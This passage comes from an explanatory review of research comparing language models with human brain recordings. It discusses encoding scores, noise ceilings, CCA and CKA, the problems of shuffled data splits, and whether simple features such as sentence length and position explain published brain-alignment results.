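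Models trained on the real fMRI data scored higher than those trained on shuffled data, by 0.028 at 160 million parameters, 0.068 at 410 million and 0.064 at 1.4 billion. These differences were statistically significant at all three sizes and equal to 5% to 13% of the noise ceiling. The ceiling is itself a plug-in CKA between two matrices with 128 components each, so part of it is also due to chance.

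Rahbar then tested whether matching the brain data made the models better at grammar, using a benchmark in which a model must prefer a grammatical sentence to an almost identical ungrammatical one. At the smallest model size, across 20 training runs, models trained with the CKA objective chose correctly 74.5% of the time and those trained without it 74.1%, a difference well within what chance could produce. The larger models showed no significant gain either.

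## What have comparisons of language models with human recordings found?

Most studies leave the language model unchanged and measure how well a regression on its activations predicts brain recordings. These regressions, called encoding models, supply most of the published evidence for alignment. Rahbar instead trained language models to match the recordings. Fewer studies use CCA. Researchers have also used CCA and related methods to find what two models share before relating it to brain recordings, or what several brains share before relating it to language models.

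### Scores close to the noise ceiling

In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues compared 43 models with three sets of brain recordings. The models ranged from GloVe, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words it tends to occur with, to GPT2-xl. The recordings were Pereira and colleagues' fMRI data from people reading passages, ECoG from five people reading 52 sentences word by word, and fMRI from five people listening to stories of about five minutes each.

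They fitted an encoding model to each voxel, electrode or brain region, divided its held-out correlation by an estimate of the dataset's noise ceiling, and reported the score of each language model's best layer. GPT2-xl reached close to 100% of the ceiling on the passages and the ECoG sentences, but 32% on the stories. GloVe scored poorly on all three.

Models that did well on one dataset tended to do well on the others. Across models, scores on the two experiments in Pereira and colleagues' data correlated at 0.94. The passage scores correlated at 0.50 with the ECoG scores and at 0.63 with the story scores. This makes it less likely that the ranking of models depends on a quirk of one dataset.

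Models that were better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles tended to have higher brain scores (a correlation of 0.44), as did models that better predicted the reading times of 180 people (0.65). Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system, like these models, is optimised for prediction.

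They also scored every model before training, with its weights still random. Untrained GPT2-xl averaged about 51% of the ceiling over the three datasets. Training raised scores by 53% on average, mostly on the passage data. On the other two datasets, it sometimes made no difference or lowered the score. Models that scored higher before training also tended to score higher afterward (a correlation of 0.74).

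Having many dimensions is not enough to explain this. When Schrimpf and colleagues gave each word a random list of 1,600 numbers, the same in every context, the scores averaged below 15%. They tentatively suggest that an untrained transformer, the type of network GPT2-xl is, still mixes each word's numbers with those of earlier words, so its activations work like a smoothed average of the recent text. Such an average changes slowly from sentence to sentence, as brain recordings do. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains can emerge*, attribute some published alignment to confounds and fragile methods.

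### Low correlations behind high scores

The correlation behind a normalised score of 1 can be quite low. Multiplying GPT2-xl's normalised scores by the ceilings that Schrimpf and colleagues estimated gives these approximate values:

| Data | Noise ceiling | Normalised score | Raw correlation | Share of the recording's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fMRI, reading passages | 0.32 | about 1 | 0.32 | 10% |
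| ECoG, reading sentences | 0.17 | about 1 | 0.17 | 3% |
| fMRI, listening to stories | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.4% |

The ceilings are low because most of what a scanner or electrode records is not a repeatable response to the text. Suppose the response to a sentence makes up 10% of a voxel's variance and the rest is noise. A model that predicted the response exactly would still have a correlation of only √0.10, or about 0.32, with the recording. No predictor can do better, so this correlation becomes a normalised score of 1.

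The ceiling also depends on how often people see each stimulus. It is 0.32 for the passage data, which have three readings of each sentence. If only noise that averages out lowered the ceiling, it would be about 0.19 with one reading and about 0.73 with thirty. The raw correlation of a model that reached the ceiling would then rise from 0.19 to 0.73 with no change in the model's activations. Schrimpf and colleagues give a ceiling of 0.82 for recordings of single neurons in monkeys looking at pictures, and researchers often show those monkeys each picture dozens of times.

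Dividing scores by the noise ceiling makes datasets with different amounts of noise easier to compare, but when the ceiling is low, a small error in estimating it changes the result a lot. If the true ceiling of the ECoG sentences were 0.22 instead of 0.17, the normalised score of 1 would fall to 0.77.

Studies also differ in whether they divide correlations or explained variance by the noise ceiling. Schrimpf and colleagues divide correlations but describe the best models as predicting nearly all the explainable variance. This matters little when the ratio is near 1, but for the stories, GPT2-xl's ratio of 0.32 must be squared, so the model explained only about 10% of the explainable variance.

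### Predicting words before they are heard

Several of the ECoG studies use the same recording, in which epilepsy patients listened to a 30-minute podcast. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* (2022), Goldstein, Zada and colleagues recorded from 1,339 electrodes in nine patients. They first asked 50 other people to read the transcript and guess each of its 5,113 words from the words before it. These people guessed 28% of the words correctly. How often they guessed a word correlated at 0.79 with the probability GPT-2 gave it.

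They then used GloVe to predict each electrode's response to each word, and kept the 160 left-hemisphere electrodes where this worked reliably. They fitted a separate model at each time lag before and after the word began. Prediction was already above chance 800 milliseconds before the word began, and was best 150 to 200 milliseconds after. When they shuffled the GloVe vectors across words, the correlation stayed near zero at every lag.

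Brain activity before a word begins could be predicted above chance even if the listener's brain doesn't anticipate the word, because neighbouring words are related. For example, the brain's response to "deep" could help predict a recording time-locked to "ocean". Goldstein and colleagues therefore removed the information that each word's vector shared with the previous word's vector, and prediction stayed above chance. They also found that when GPT-2 guessed a word wrongly, brain activity matched the guessed word before the spoken word began and the spoken word afterwards. This second result is harder to explain by overlap between neighbouring words, although GPT-2's guess also depends on the preceding words.

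Goldstein, Grinstein-Dabush and colleagues (2024), in *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language*, tested whether the mapping extends to words that were not used to fit the regression. They used all 81 electrodes in the inferior frontal gyrus, a frontal language area, in three patients, without first selecting those that a language model could predict. They took one occurrence of each of 1,100 different words from the podcast and reduced GPT-2's 1,600 dimensions to 50 principal components. They then fitted the regression to 990 words and predicted the pattern of activity across electrodes for the other 110.

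Prediction accuracy was above chance from about 700 milliseconds before the word began until well after it, and peaked about 200 milliseconds after it began. Accuracy was near zero when the researchers mismatched words and activations. It was not significant in the precentral gyrus, a neighbouring area mainly involved in movement. GPT-2 predicted the recordings better than GloVe did.

Goldstein and colleagues also replaced each test word's activations with those of the most similar training word, for example using "baboon" to predict the response to "monkey". This lowered the correlation, so the regression was doing more than reproducing the response to a similar training word. They take the result as evidence that the brain and the model arrange words in a common geometry. But the regression can stretch GPT-2's activations, so the relative distances between words may differ between the two.

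### Larger models

In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the podcast to compare models from four families: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT and Llama 2. The models had between 82 million and 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The ECoG data came from ten patients, and they analyzed 160 electrodes in eight of them. For each model, they took each electrode's highest held-out correlation across all layers and 161 time lags, then averaged these values across electrodes.

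The average prediction score rose roughly with the logarithm of model size and levelled off at around 7 billion parameters. The 66-billion-parameter OPT model did worse than smaller ones. Because model families differ in their training text, Hong and colleagues also compared four GPT-Neo models trained on the same text, with 125 million to 20 billion parameters. The larger models predicted about a third of the electrodes significantly better than the smallest did, and the layer that predicted best was closer to the input in larger models.

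Larger models differ in other ways that could raise their scores. They have more dimensions, from 768 in the smallest model to 8,192 in the largest, so Hong and colleagues reduced all of them to the same number of principal components. The scores were lower overall but still rose with size. Larger models also have more layers, which gives more chances to find a high correlation. With 161 lags, a model with 6 layers has 966 combinations of layer and lag, while one with 80 layers has 12,880. For about 5,000 independent words and no true relationship, the larger search would raise the highest correlation by only about 0.01 more than the smaller one, and by less once we allow for the similarity of neighbouring layers and lags. The extra layers therefore probably explain little of the trend.

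The smallest GPT-Neo model scored higher than an untrained copy of itself at every layer. It also scored higher than GloVe and a set of speech features. Training therefore matters in these data, which fits less easily with Schrimpf and colleagues' finding that untrained models sometimes did as well as trained ones on the smaller ECoG dataset.

These three studies agree, but they used the same story, came from the same group of laboratories and probably included many of the same patients. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same result from three unrelated samples would be.

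### Languages the regression never saw

Until recently, most of this evidence came from English. *Multilingual Computational Models Reveal Shared Brain Responses to 21 Languages* (de Varda, Malik-Moraleda and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 multilingual models of 8 types with fMRI recordings. The team used existing recordings for 12 languages, in which people listened to a short passage in their native language, and collected new recordings for 9 more. An earlier abstract, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, gives 24 participants for the existing recordings and 27 for the new ones. *Nature Neuroscience* published the full study in November 2026.

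In the first experiment, the researchers fitted regressions from a model's activations to responses in the left hemisphere's language network. When they trained and tested within one language, the average correlation over models was about 0.23. When they trained on all the other languages and tested on the one left out, it was almost as high, at about 0.22. Frontier's *A shared meaning component across languages in the human brain* (2026) takes both figures from the preprint. Transfer was best for the models that gave the most similar activations to a sentence and its translation, as expected if the predictions rely on a representation the languages share.

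In a harder second experiment, de Varda and colleagues trained regressions on the first experiment's data and on English data that included Pereira and colleagues' passages and recordings of people listening to stories. They then tested the regressions on speakers of the 9 new languages. The predictions still transferred, even though the test participants heard a different text in another language and some of the training participants had read instead of listened. Word length and word frequency did not account for the result, and de Varda and colleagues found no evidence that transfer was better between languages with similar grammar or sounds.

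The preprint *Multilingual Computational Models Capture a Shared Meaning Component in Brain Responses* concludes that the shared component is mainly meaning, though its abstract says only that the component "appears to be related to" meaning. The study had two or three people per language, so it can show that transfer works on average but provides little evidence about any single language.

In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, native speakers of English, Chinese and French listened to the same story in their own languages. Regressions trained on listeners of one language predicted the brain activity of listeners of another in high-level language regions and in the default mode network, which is active when people follow a narrative. The middle layers of models trained on different languages were also especially similar to one another. Because everyone heard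 the same story, the regressions did not have to generalise to new content, unlike those in the second experiment of de Varda and colleagues.

### CCA between a speech model and a text model

Chen, He and colleagues (2023), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech and Language Models Extract Similar Representations as Human Brain?*, applied CCA to two models and then tested the result on brain recordings. The models were GPT2-xl, which received the text and has 1,600 dimensions, and Wav2Vec2.0, which learns from raw audio and has 768. The recordings were ECoG from 16 people who listened to 599 sentences. The team analysed 822 electrodes that responded to speech, most of them in areas that process sound or control speech movements.

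In one study, researchers fitted ridge encoding models to predict each electrode's response from the activations of GPT2-xl or Wav2Vec2.0 over the preceding 400 milliseconds. The score for each electrode was the share of variance explained, divided by a ceiling estimated from repeated playings of the same sentences. Both models beat a baseline that used only the sound spectrum, and Wav2Vec2.0 did better than GPT2-xl. In the auditory cortex, the two models' predictions shared nearly half their variance.

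Next, they ran CCA between the two sets of activations and kept the 50 most strongly correlated pairs of weighted sums. These 50 dimensions accounted for most of both models' ability to predict brain activity. The remaining dimensions of Wav2Vec2.0 still predicted some brain activity, but those of GPT2-xl added little. So nearly everything in GPT2-xl that helped to predict activity at these electrodes was also present in Wav2Vec2.0, which was trained only on speech.

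The CCA had 58,943 time steps, far more than the two models' combined 2,368 dimensions, so no canonical correlation was forced to be 1. If the time steps were independent, chance alone would give a mean squared correlation of 1,600/58,943, or 0.03. But they are far from independent, because Chen and colleagues repeated each word's GPT2-xl activations for as long as the word lasted, and speech activations also change gradually. If the 599 sentences contain roughly 4,800 words, the chance value could be as high as a third.

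Inflated canonical correlations are less of a problem than usual in this design. The CCA did not use the brain recordings, so a spurious match between the two models cannot have fitted noise in the recordings. It would only put useless dimensions among the 50.

Chen and colleagues then asked what the 50 dimensions contain. They used CCA again to relate these dimensions to the sound spectrum, to GloVe word vectors, and to the part of GPT2-xl's middle-layer activations that its first layer could not predict, which they treated as information about context. The contextual part predicted the brain recordings about as well as all the shared dimensions did, and better than the other two. But the contextual features come from GPT2-xl, which gave them an advantage in matching dimensions extracted from the same model.

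### A shared space for eight brains

ECoG electrodes sit in different places in each patient, so the columns of one patient's data don't correspond to the columns of another's. The same problem arises between X and Y. Bhattacharjee, Zada and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning brains into a shared space improves their alignment*, dealt with the mismatch between patients before bringing in a language model. They used recordings from eight patients listening to a podcast, with 184 electrodes in total and between 8 and 43 per patient.

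Their shared response model treats each patient's recording Yᵢ, with one row per word, as

Yᵢ = S Wᵢᵀ + noise

where S has five columns that are common to all patients and Wᵢ holds the patient's own weights. The method chooses S and the weights to make the total squared error as small as possible. Like CCA, it looks for weighted sums that agree across datasets. But the columns of Wᵢ must have length 1 and be at right angles to one another, so the method can't magnify a direction in which a patient's recording hardly varies.

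They then predicted the five shared features from GPT2-xl's last layer, reduced to 50 principal components. With 5,013 words and tenfold cross-validation, each regression had about 4,500 training words for 50 predictors, which makes substantial overfitting unlikely. The researchers also estimated the shared space from the training words only and tested on a continuous stretch of the story.

The correlation between predicted and actual shared features peaked at 0.405, about 200 milliseconds after the word. Five ordinary principal components of all the electrodes gave significantly lower scores, so reducing the number of dimensions did not by itself produce the gain. Shuffling the activations reduced the correlation to about zero.

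Bhattacharjee and colleagues next projected each patient's data into the shared space and back to that patient's electrodes, which removes any activity outside the five shared directions. The average peak correlation rose 37%, from 0.188 to 0.257, and 131 of the 184 electrodes improved significantly. The result shows that the activity GPT2-xl predicts is largely shared across patients. The projection also removes this unshared activity from the test data, so the two correlations have different targets and the increase does not mean that GPT2-xl explains more of the original recordings.

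Regressions trained on seven patients also predicted the eighth about as well as regressions trained on that patient's own data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues then reconstructed each patient's original recordings from those of the other seven, without a language model. The correlation ranged from 0.216 to 0.368 across patients, and its average of 0.284 can serve as a rough noise ceiling. GPT2-xl's correlation of 0.188 for the original recordings is about two thirds of that ceiling, although the other patients had also heard the speaker's voice and GPT2-xl had only the transcript.

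Language models can also help explain the similarity between a speaker's brain and a listener's. Zada, Goldstein and colleagues recorded ECoG from five pairs of patients in face-to-face conversation and used a model's activations as a common space between the two brains (*A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain*, 2023). Hong, Shao and Feng used MEG, with one speaker telling eight stories to 22 listeners (*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, 2026).

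Instead of using activations, Hong, Shao and Feng asked five language models, including GPT-4.1, and 20 people to rate 766 words on ten aspects of meaning, such as movement, time and emotion. Both sets of ratings helped to predict listeners' brain activity from the speaker's, beyond what the sounds of speech could explain. Larger models came closer to the human ratings, but the models differed most from people on whether a word concerns living things, emotion or social life. Two sets of ratings can therefore predict brain activity about equally well overall while capturing different things.

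### Debiased CKA with fMRI

Schrimpf and colleagues repeated their main comparison with a distance-based score like RSA, which fits no weights. The results were similar, including for untrained models, so the high scores do not come only from the regression's flexibility.

*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, by Iñigo Parra, is one of the few studies to apply debiased CKA to a language model and fMRI. It uses data from the smaller experiment by Pereira and colleagues, which had 243 sentences and six participants. Parra chose voxels in language areas from a standard brain atlas and kept the 10% with the most repeatable responses. The CKA analysis covers one model, opt-2.7b, which has 32 layers and 2,560 dimensions. Parra averaged the model's activations over the tokens of each sentence.

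With the model intact, CKA rose through the layers and peaked in the last layer at 0.61 to 0.87, depending on the participant. Parra then set to zero the part of the input that encodes each word's position in the sentence. With this change, CKA fell to between 0.25 and 0.37 around layers 20 to 25, rose briefly at layer 28 and fell again. Parra concludes that alignment depends on information about word order. But a model trained with this information may also malfunction in other ways without it, so the drop does not isolate the effect of word order.

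The peak values are surprisingly high for fMRI. In the same study, opt-2.7b had the best encoding score, 0.65, which is a raw correlation of about 0.21 after undoing the division by the ceiling of 0.32. The regression thus predicted roughly 4% of a typical voxel's variance. We can compare this with CKA because, in the formula for linear CKA given earlier, replacing every model variance λᵢ by the largest one shows that

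CKA ≤ R² · √d_Y

where R² is the share of the recording's variance that a regression on X could explain with unlimited data, and d_Y is the recording's effective dimension. With an R² of 0.04, a CKA of 0.61 requires an effective dimension of about 200, and 0.87 requires about 400. A regression fitted to fewer than 200 sentences underestimates R², which may account for part of the gap. At an R² of 0.10, the required values drop to about 35 and 70.

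The match therefore looks much stronger when measured by CKA than by encoding scores. The model and brain may share a few strong directions, to which CKA gives most weight. These directions could reflect meaning, the topic of the passage or the length of the sentence. Parra does not compare the CKA scores with scores for shuffled passages, which would show how high CKA goes when sentences no longer match. Debiasing removes the inflation from having few independent stimuli, but not the resemblance between sentences of the same passage.

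Parra's other two claims rest on the encoding scores. The first is that the match survives dimension reduction. Parra reduced each participant's fMRI data to 50 principal components, which kept 75–80% of the variance, and the scores of intact models did not change reliably, so the result does not depend on having a very large number of voxels. The reduction does not address the model's dimensions, which still outnumbered the sentences, but held-out testing guards against most of the overfitting they could cause.

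The second claim is that the match is specific to human language. Parra scored three models trained to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Their architecture and training objective are similar to those of BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They scored at most 0.03, while the lowest-scoring model trained on text scored 0.23. This difference rules out the idea that every large trained transformer predicts the brain well.

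Protein models, however, take amino acid sequences as input and have no vocabulary for English words, so they may lose most of the information in a sentence before their first layer. In Schrimpf and colleagues' study, untrained GPT2-xl, which has learned nothing about language but receives a distinct input for each token, averaged about half the noise ceiling. The protein models may therefore have failed as much because of their input vocabulary as because of what they had learned.

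## How much of a score remains after controls?

A score above its null baseline can still come from something as simple as the number of words in each sentence. Researchers test for this by fitting predictors that contain only simple information and measuring how much the language model adds. On the reading passages that much of this literature uses, these simple predictors account for most of the score. In other recordings, linguistic context makes a small contribution that simple features do not explain.

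### Predicting a sentence from its neighbours

With shuffled splits, a regression can exploit the resemblance between neighbouring sentences. Suppose 20% of a voxel's variance is common to the four sentences of a passage, perhaps because of the topic, the reader's alertness or a slow change in the scanner. If three of the sentences are in the training set, their average response predicts the fourth with a correlation of about 0.29. This prediction uses no language model, but its correlation is close to the noise ceiling of 0.32.

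Feghhi and colleagues built a competing model, the orthogonal autocorrelated sequences model (OASM), that uses only this resemblance. It has one row and one column for each sentence. Each row starts with a 1 in the sentence's own column and 0 elsewhere, and a smoothing filter then spreads the 1 over the columns of the other sentences in the passage. Sentences from the same passage therefore have similar rows, while rows from different passages share no nonzero columns. If the analyst holds out a whole passage, its columns contain only zeros in the training set, so OASM can do no better than predict the average response.

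On shuffled splits of the passage data, OASM outperformed GPT2-xl and accounted for most of what GPT2-xl predicted, about 82% in the larger experiment and 63% in the smaller one. On the ECoG sentences, it did 92% as well as GPT2-xl. On the stories, it explained over 100 times as much variance as GPT2-xl, mainly because GPT2-xl explained almost none.

Shuffling also changes which layer looks best. With shuffled splits, GPT2-xl's early and late layers predicted the passage data best, but with contiguous splits the middle layers did. Across layers, the two sets of scores correlated at −0.93 in the larger experiment and −0.76 in the smaller one. Using shuffled splits to find the most brain-like layer would therefore tend to select one that scores poorly with contiguous splits.

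### Dividing up the explained variance

Contiguous splits remove this leak, but a model can still predict the recording through simple properties of the text. To measure how much, Feghhi and colleagues used variance partitioning. They scored each regression by the share of variance it explains in held-out data:

R² = 1 − (squared error of the regression) / (squared error of always predicting the training average)

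They fitted one regression on the language model's activations, one on a set of simple features M, and one on both together. The language model's unique contribution is the gain from adding it to M. The share of its score that M accounts for is

Ω = 1 − (R² of both − R² of M) / (R² of the language model)

Ω is 100% if adding the language model to M does not improve the predictions, and 0% if the two predict entirely different parts of the recording.

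Two problems can distort Ω. GPT2-xl has 1,600 dimensions, while sentence length and position together have only five. A single regression penalty strong enough to control the 1,600 would also suppress the five, so Feghhi and colleagues gave each group of features its own penalty. A regression on all the features can also overfit and predict worse than a regression on only some of them. They therefore used the best-scoring combination of features for each voxel, requiring it to include the language model when they were measuring what the model adds.

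### Untrained models

Schrimpf and colleagues took the high scores of untrained GPT2-xl as a hint that the transformer design itself might make a network more brain-like. Feghhi and colleagues tested this explanation on the passage data against two other features, the number of words in a sentence and the sentence's position in the passage.

These features explained more variance than any regression that included untrained GPT2-xl. Ω was 98.4% in the larger experiment and 100% in the smaller one. Adding untrained GPT2-xl significantly improved prediction in fewer than 2% of voxels, and in none after correcting for the number of tests.

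The activations of an untrained network reflect both sentence length and sentence position. Summing over tokens makes the activations grow with sentence length. GPT2-xl also adds a list of numbers to each token according to its place in the text. These lists are random before training, but they are the same for every passage, so the third sentences of two passages receive similar additions and have similar activations. A high score for an untrained model on these data is therefore not evidence that the transformer design resembles the brain.

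### Trained models

For trained GPT2-xl, Feghhi and colleagues added increasingly complex features to length and position. They first added a static vector for each content word, similar to GloVe's, and then a vector for the word's sense, which distinguishes the computer mouse from the animal. Third, they added a representation of sentence structure, made by averaging GPT2-xl's activations over 100 sentences with the same grammatical structure as the original but different content words.

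GPT2-xl alone had an R² of 0.0315 in the larger experiment and 0.0371 in the smaller one. The table shows the R² of the simple features, the R² after adding GPT2-xl, and Ω.

| Features | Larger: alone | Larger: with GPT2-xl | Larger: Ω | Smaller: alone | Smaller: with GPT2-xl | Smaller: Ω |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and position | 0.0147 | 0.0340 | 39.1% | 0.0333 | 0.0477 | 60.7% |
| + static word vectors | 0.0285 | 0.0362 | 81.2% | 0.0478 | 0.0528 | 90.1% |
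| + word senses | 0.0324 | 0.0377 | 86.2% | 0.0508 | 0.0548 | 92.5% |
| + sentence structure | 0.0354 | 0.0388 | 89.9% | 0.0576 | 0.0579 | 97.8% |

In the second row for the larger experiment, adding GPT2-xl to length, position and word vectors raises R² from 0.0285 to 0.0362, so GPT2-xl's unique contribution is 0.0077. This is 24% of its own score of 0.0315, and the simple features account for the other 76%. The published figure of 81.2% differs slightly because Feghhi and colleagues computed Ω for each participant and then averaged. Adding the simple features to GPT2-xl raises R² by 0.0047. Either set can predict the remaining 0.0238 of the combined R².

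The static vectors were averaged activations from another transformer, RoBERTa-Large, so they might have contained some contextual information. Replacing them with GloVe vectors gave similar results, with Ω values of 82% and 87%. The last row of the table is harder to interpret because the structure features come from GPT2-xl itself and keep each sentence's length.

On the ECoG sentences, a comparison model that encodes only a word's position in its sentence had an Ω of 82%. On the stories, GPT2-xl did not predict activity in any of the 60 brain regions significantly better than the training average did.

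### 45 models on the same three datasets

Hadidi and colleagues, who include all the researchers on the first study, published a larger version of it in *Nature Communications* in April 2026. They tested 45 models, 36 of which Schrimpf and colleagues had used, and combined the activations of a sentence's tokens in three ways. They also corrected the original analysis of the passages, which had mistakenly given the models sentences from other passages on the same topic as context.

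The controls here were position and word rate, plus GloVe for the passages. They accounted for over 85% of the variance that GPT2-xl explained on the passages, over 80% on the ECoG sentences and nearly all of it on the stories. Adding GPT2-xl to these controls significantly improved prediction in about 3.4% of voxels, 4.7% of electrodes and none of the story regions. Three other models, including one from the Llama family, gave similar results. For untrained GPT2-xl, position and word rate alone accounted for over 98% of the explained variance on every dataset.

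Hadidi and colleagues picked the best of GPT2-xl's 48 layers on the test data, so to keep the comparison fair, they also allowed 48 settings for the simple models. They got nearly identical results when they chose layers and settings on separate validation data.

Several of Schrimpf and colleagues' comparisons between models did not hold under contiguous splits. GPT-style models, which read text from left to right, no longer consistently beat models that read in both directions. With the last token's activations, left-to-right models scored significantly higher in 51% of pairwise comparisons, but in fewer than 10% with averaged or summed activations. Using the last token probably favours models trained to carry the whole preceding text forward to that point. Models that predicted the next word better also no longer had higher brain scores once Hadidi and colleagues left out the two static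 models, which did badly on both measures.

The results also weaken Kauf and colleagues' conclusion that word meaning, not sentence structure, drives the match on the passages. Hadidi and colleagues found that position and word rate accounted for about 55% of what GloVe predicts and over 80% of what their structure features predict. They argue that the passage data cannot separate the linguistic features behind a model's score.

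### How far the criticism reaches

Samuel Nastase, a co-author of several of the podcast studies, reviewed a preprint of this work in *Open reviews* (2025). He agrees that shuffled splits undermined core results but warns readers against rejecting the whole approach, because most of the published studies he checked had held out contiguous stretches of text or entire stories. Hadidi and colleagues' survey supports this, since only one of the 28 studies that used other datasets had shuffled. They write in the published paper that it is not a blanket critique of the field.

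Nastase also doubts that a failure on these datasets would carry over to better ones, because these have between five and ten participants each and use short, partly artificial texts. Studies of about 100 people listening or reading, and of a few people hearing five hours of stories, found that models that predict the next word better tend to have higher brain scores. Hadidi and colleagues accept that their analysis does not settle the question for such data.

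Another objection is that restricting the analysis to the language network may favour simple alternatives to language models. A voxel that responds strongly to every sentence can qualify for the network, but an encoding model can only predict differences between sentences. Hadidi and colleagues list this as a limitation, although they cite evidence that responses in these regions also differ reliably between sentences.

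### When a control removes real signal

Variance partitioning shows that two sets of features predict the same part of a recording, but not which of them the brain responds to. In the ECoG sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from the first word to the last, and the original study of these data interpreted the rise as the brain building up the sentence's meaning. Every sentence has eight words, so position and accumulated meaning increase together.

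Suppose an electrode responds only to accumulated meaning, and GPT2-xl represents that meaning perfectly. If word position has a correlation of 0.9 with accumulated meaning, position alone will explain 0.9², or 81%, of the variance that GPT2-xl explains. Ω will be 81%, almost exactly the published figure, even though the electrode doesn't respond to position. An electrode that responds only to position could produce a similar figure in a noisy recording. Hadidi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the predicted responses reflect position, linguistic content that varies with position, or both.

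Static word vectors are simpler than GPT2-xl, but they capture word meaning, which is part of understanding language. A high Ω for word vectors is therefore evidence against a contribution from context, but the match could still reflect language processing. In the larger passage experiment, length and position account for 39% of GPT2-xl's score, and adding word vectors raises this to 81%.

Limited data can also inflate Ω. With about 336 training sentences, a regression estimates five weights much more accurately than 1,600, so the simple features get closer to their best possible score than the language model does. In *Scale matters*, the reviewed preprint of Hong and colleagues' study of model size, encoding scores on the podcast recordings kept rising as the training data grew from 10% to 25%, 50% and then all of the available words. A language model's unique contribution, when estimated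 from a few hundred sentences, is therefore probably an underestimate.

### A test that no language model passed

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, proposes a stricter test, L-PACT, that requires several kinds of evidence at once. It has four requirements, which Jia calls gates. Jia applies the test to three existing datasets: Brain Treebank, the podcast ECoG recordings and MEG-MASC, a set of MEG recordings. The last column counts comparisons that looked positive before Jia applied the controls.

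| Gate | What the language model has to do | Looked positive |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Predict held-out activity better than simple baselines and better than the best of a set of controls | 196 of 414 beat the simple baselines |
| Relational | Relate to the recorded channels in the same pattern as a brain does, more closely than the controls | 1,224 of 2,304 |
| Mechanism stripping | Lose accuracy when Jia removes one kind of information, and lose most where that information should matter | 2,710 of 4,320 |
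| Reliability | Reach a set fraction of the similarity between brain recordings | 809 reached a quarter of it |

The controls include random features with as many dimensions as the model, random features that change as slowly as the model's, and the model's own activations shifted in time, computed with altered context, or taken from the wrong layer. To count as aligned, a comparison has to pass every gate and replicate across participants or recording sessions. Jia combined the evidence into 146 final comparisons, none of which passed any gate, and classified all of them as explained by the controls.

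Jia also showed that the test can detect a strong relationship. A simulated signal implanted in the data passed all four gates. In Brain Treebank, Jia used the recording from one session in place of the model and compared it with the recording from another. The substitute passed the relational gate on all nine summary measures.

Jia's simulation shows that a known signal passes, but not how weak a real signal can be and still pass. Implanting signals of decreasing strength, down to the R² of 0.03 that GPT2-xl reaches on the passages, would answer this. The podcast data suggest that the minimum strength may be high, because when Jia compared one listener's brain with another's, the pair passed the relational gate on none of the nine measures. Jia did not test brain recordings on the predictive or mechanism-stripping gates, so we don't know whether a second human brain would pass the full test.

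Some of the controls are also hard to beat for reasons that have little to do with chance. Activations from the wrong layer of the same model contain much of the same linguistic information as the right layer, so beating them shows that one layer is special, not that the model matches the brain. Activations with an altered context can still represent the current word. Comparing the model with the best of eight controls makes the test harder still. If the scores of the model and the eight controls differed only by independent noise, the model would score highest one time in nine. To score highest half the time, it would need a true advantage of about 1.4 standard deviations of that noise.

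Requiring a result to meet all six conditions in Jia's formula also makes real effects easier to miss. If a real effect had an 80% chance of meeting each condition, and the conditions were independent, it would meet all six only 26% of the time. Jia accepts that the controls can absorb real language-related signal and that the test sacrifices sensitivity to support strong claims.

Strict controls don't fully explain the result, however. Only 35 of the 414 predictive comparisons had a positive held-out correlation before the controls were applied, whereas a model unrelated to the recordings would have one about half the time. Most comparisons therefore had no predictive success for the controls to explain. By contrast, even the smallest GPT-Neo model in Hong and colleagues' podcast study beat an untrained copy of itself, so Jia's analysis was probably less sensitive to language-model features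 than theirs. It also covered only six small models, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters, and 134 of the 146 final comparisons came from MEG-MASC. These limitations make the result weak evidence that alignment is absent, though it is still good evidence that positive raw scores are easy to obtain without alignment.

### Speech models and simple features of sound

Models that take sound as input have a similar problem, with acoustics instead of sentence length. *Interpretable embeddings of speech explain and enhance the brain encoding performance* (Shimizu, Antonello and colleagues, 2026) used ECoG recordings from people listening to a podcast to compare three speech models (Whisper, HuBERT and WavLM) with six sets of interpretable features. The features describe the sound spectrum, how it changes over time and frequency, whether anyone is speaking, the speech sounds, the grammar and the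 word meanings.

The six sets accounted for most of the variance that the speech models predicted. Deeper layers carried less of the acoustic information relevant to the brain and more of the higher-level information. The speech models also contained information about meaning that helped predict brain activity beyond what the lower-level features could account for. This contribution grew with model size and with the amount of preceding audio the model received.

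The amount of audio context that gives the highest score depends on the model. In the 2025 preprint *Interpretable Embeddings of Speech Enhance and Explain Brain Encoding Performance*, scores on the same recordings peaked with 30 seconds of context for Whisper and HuBERT but with 5 seconds for WavLM. An earlier EEG study had found a peak at 5 to 10 seconds for Whisper and took it as a sign of the time window that EEG reflects. But if the peak changes with the model while the brain data stay the same, it cannot be a property of the brain alone.

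*Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) makes a similar comparison between Whisper and interpretable features computed directly from the sound wave, using ECoG responses to natural audio. In one patient's held-out data, 69% of the variance explained by the two together was shared, 25% was unique to Whisper and 6% was unique to the interpretable features. Whisper alone explained 94% of the total, so the interpretable features accounted for 69/94, or 73%, of its score. The remaining share is larger than the one left for GPT2-xl on the reading passages. In four of six patients, the interpretable features also explained some variance that Whisper did not.

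### What context adds

Some recent studies are designed to avoid the problems of the passage data. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (Lepori, Kay and Tuckute, 2026) used high-resolution fMRI from eight people who heard each of 200 unrelated sentences three times, in varying order. Because the sentences did not form passages, position in a passage could not help predict the responses. The alternative predictor was surprisal, which measures how unexpected the words are given the preceding text.

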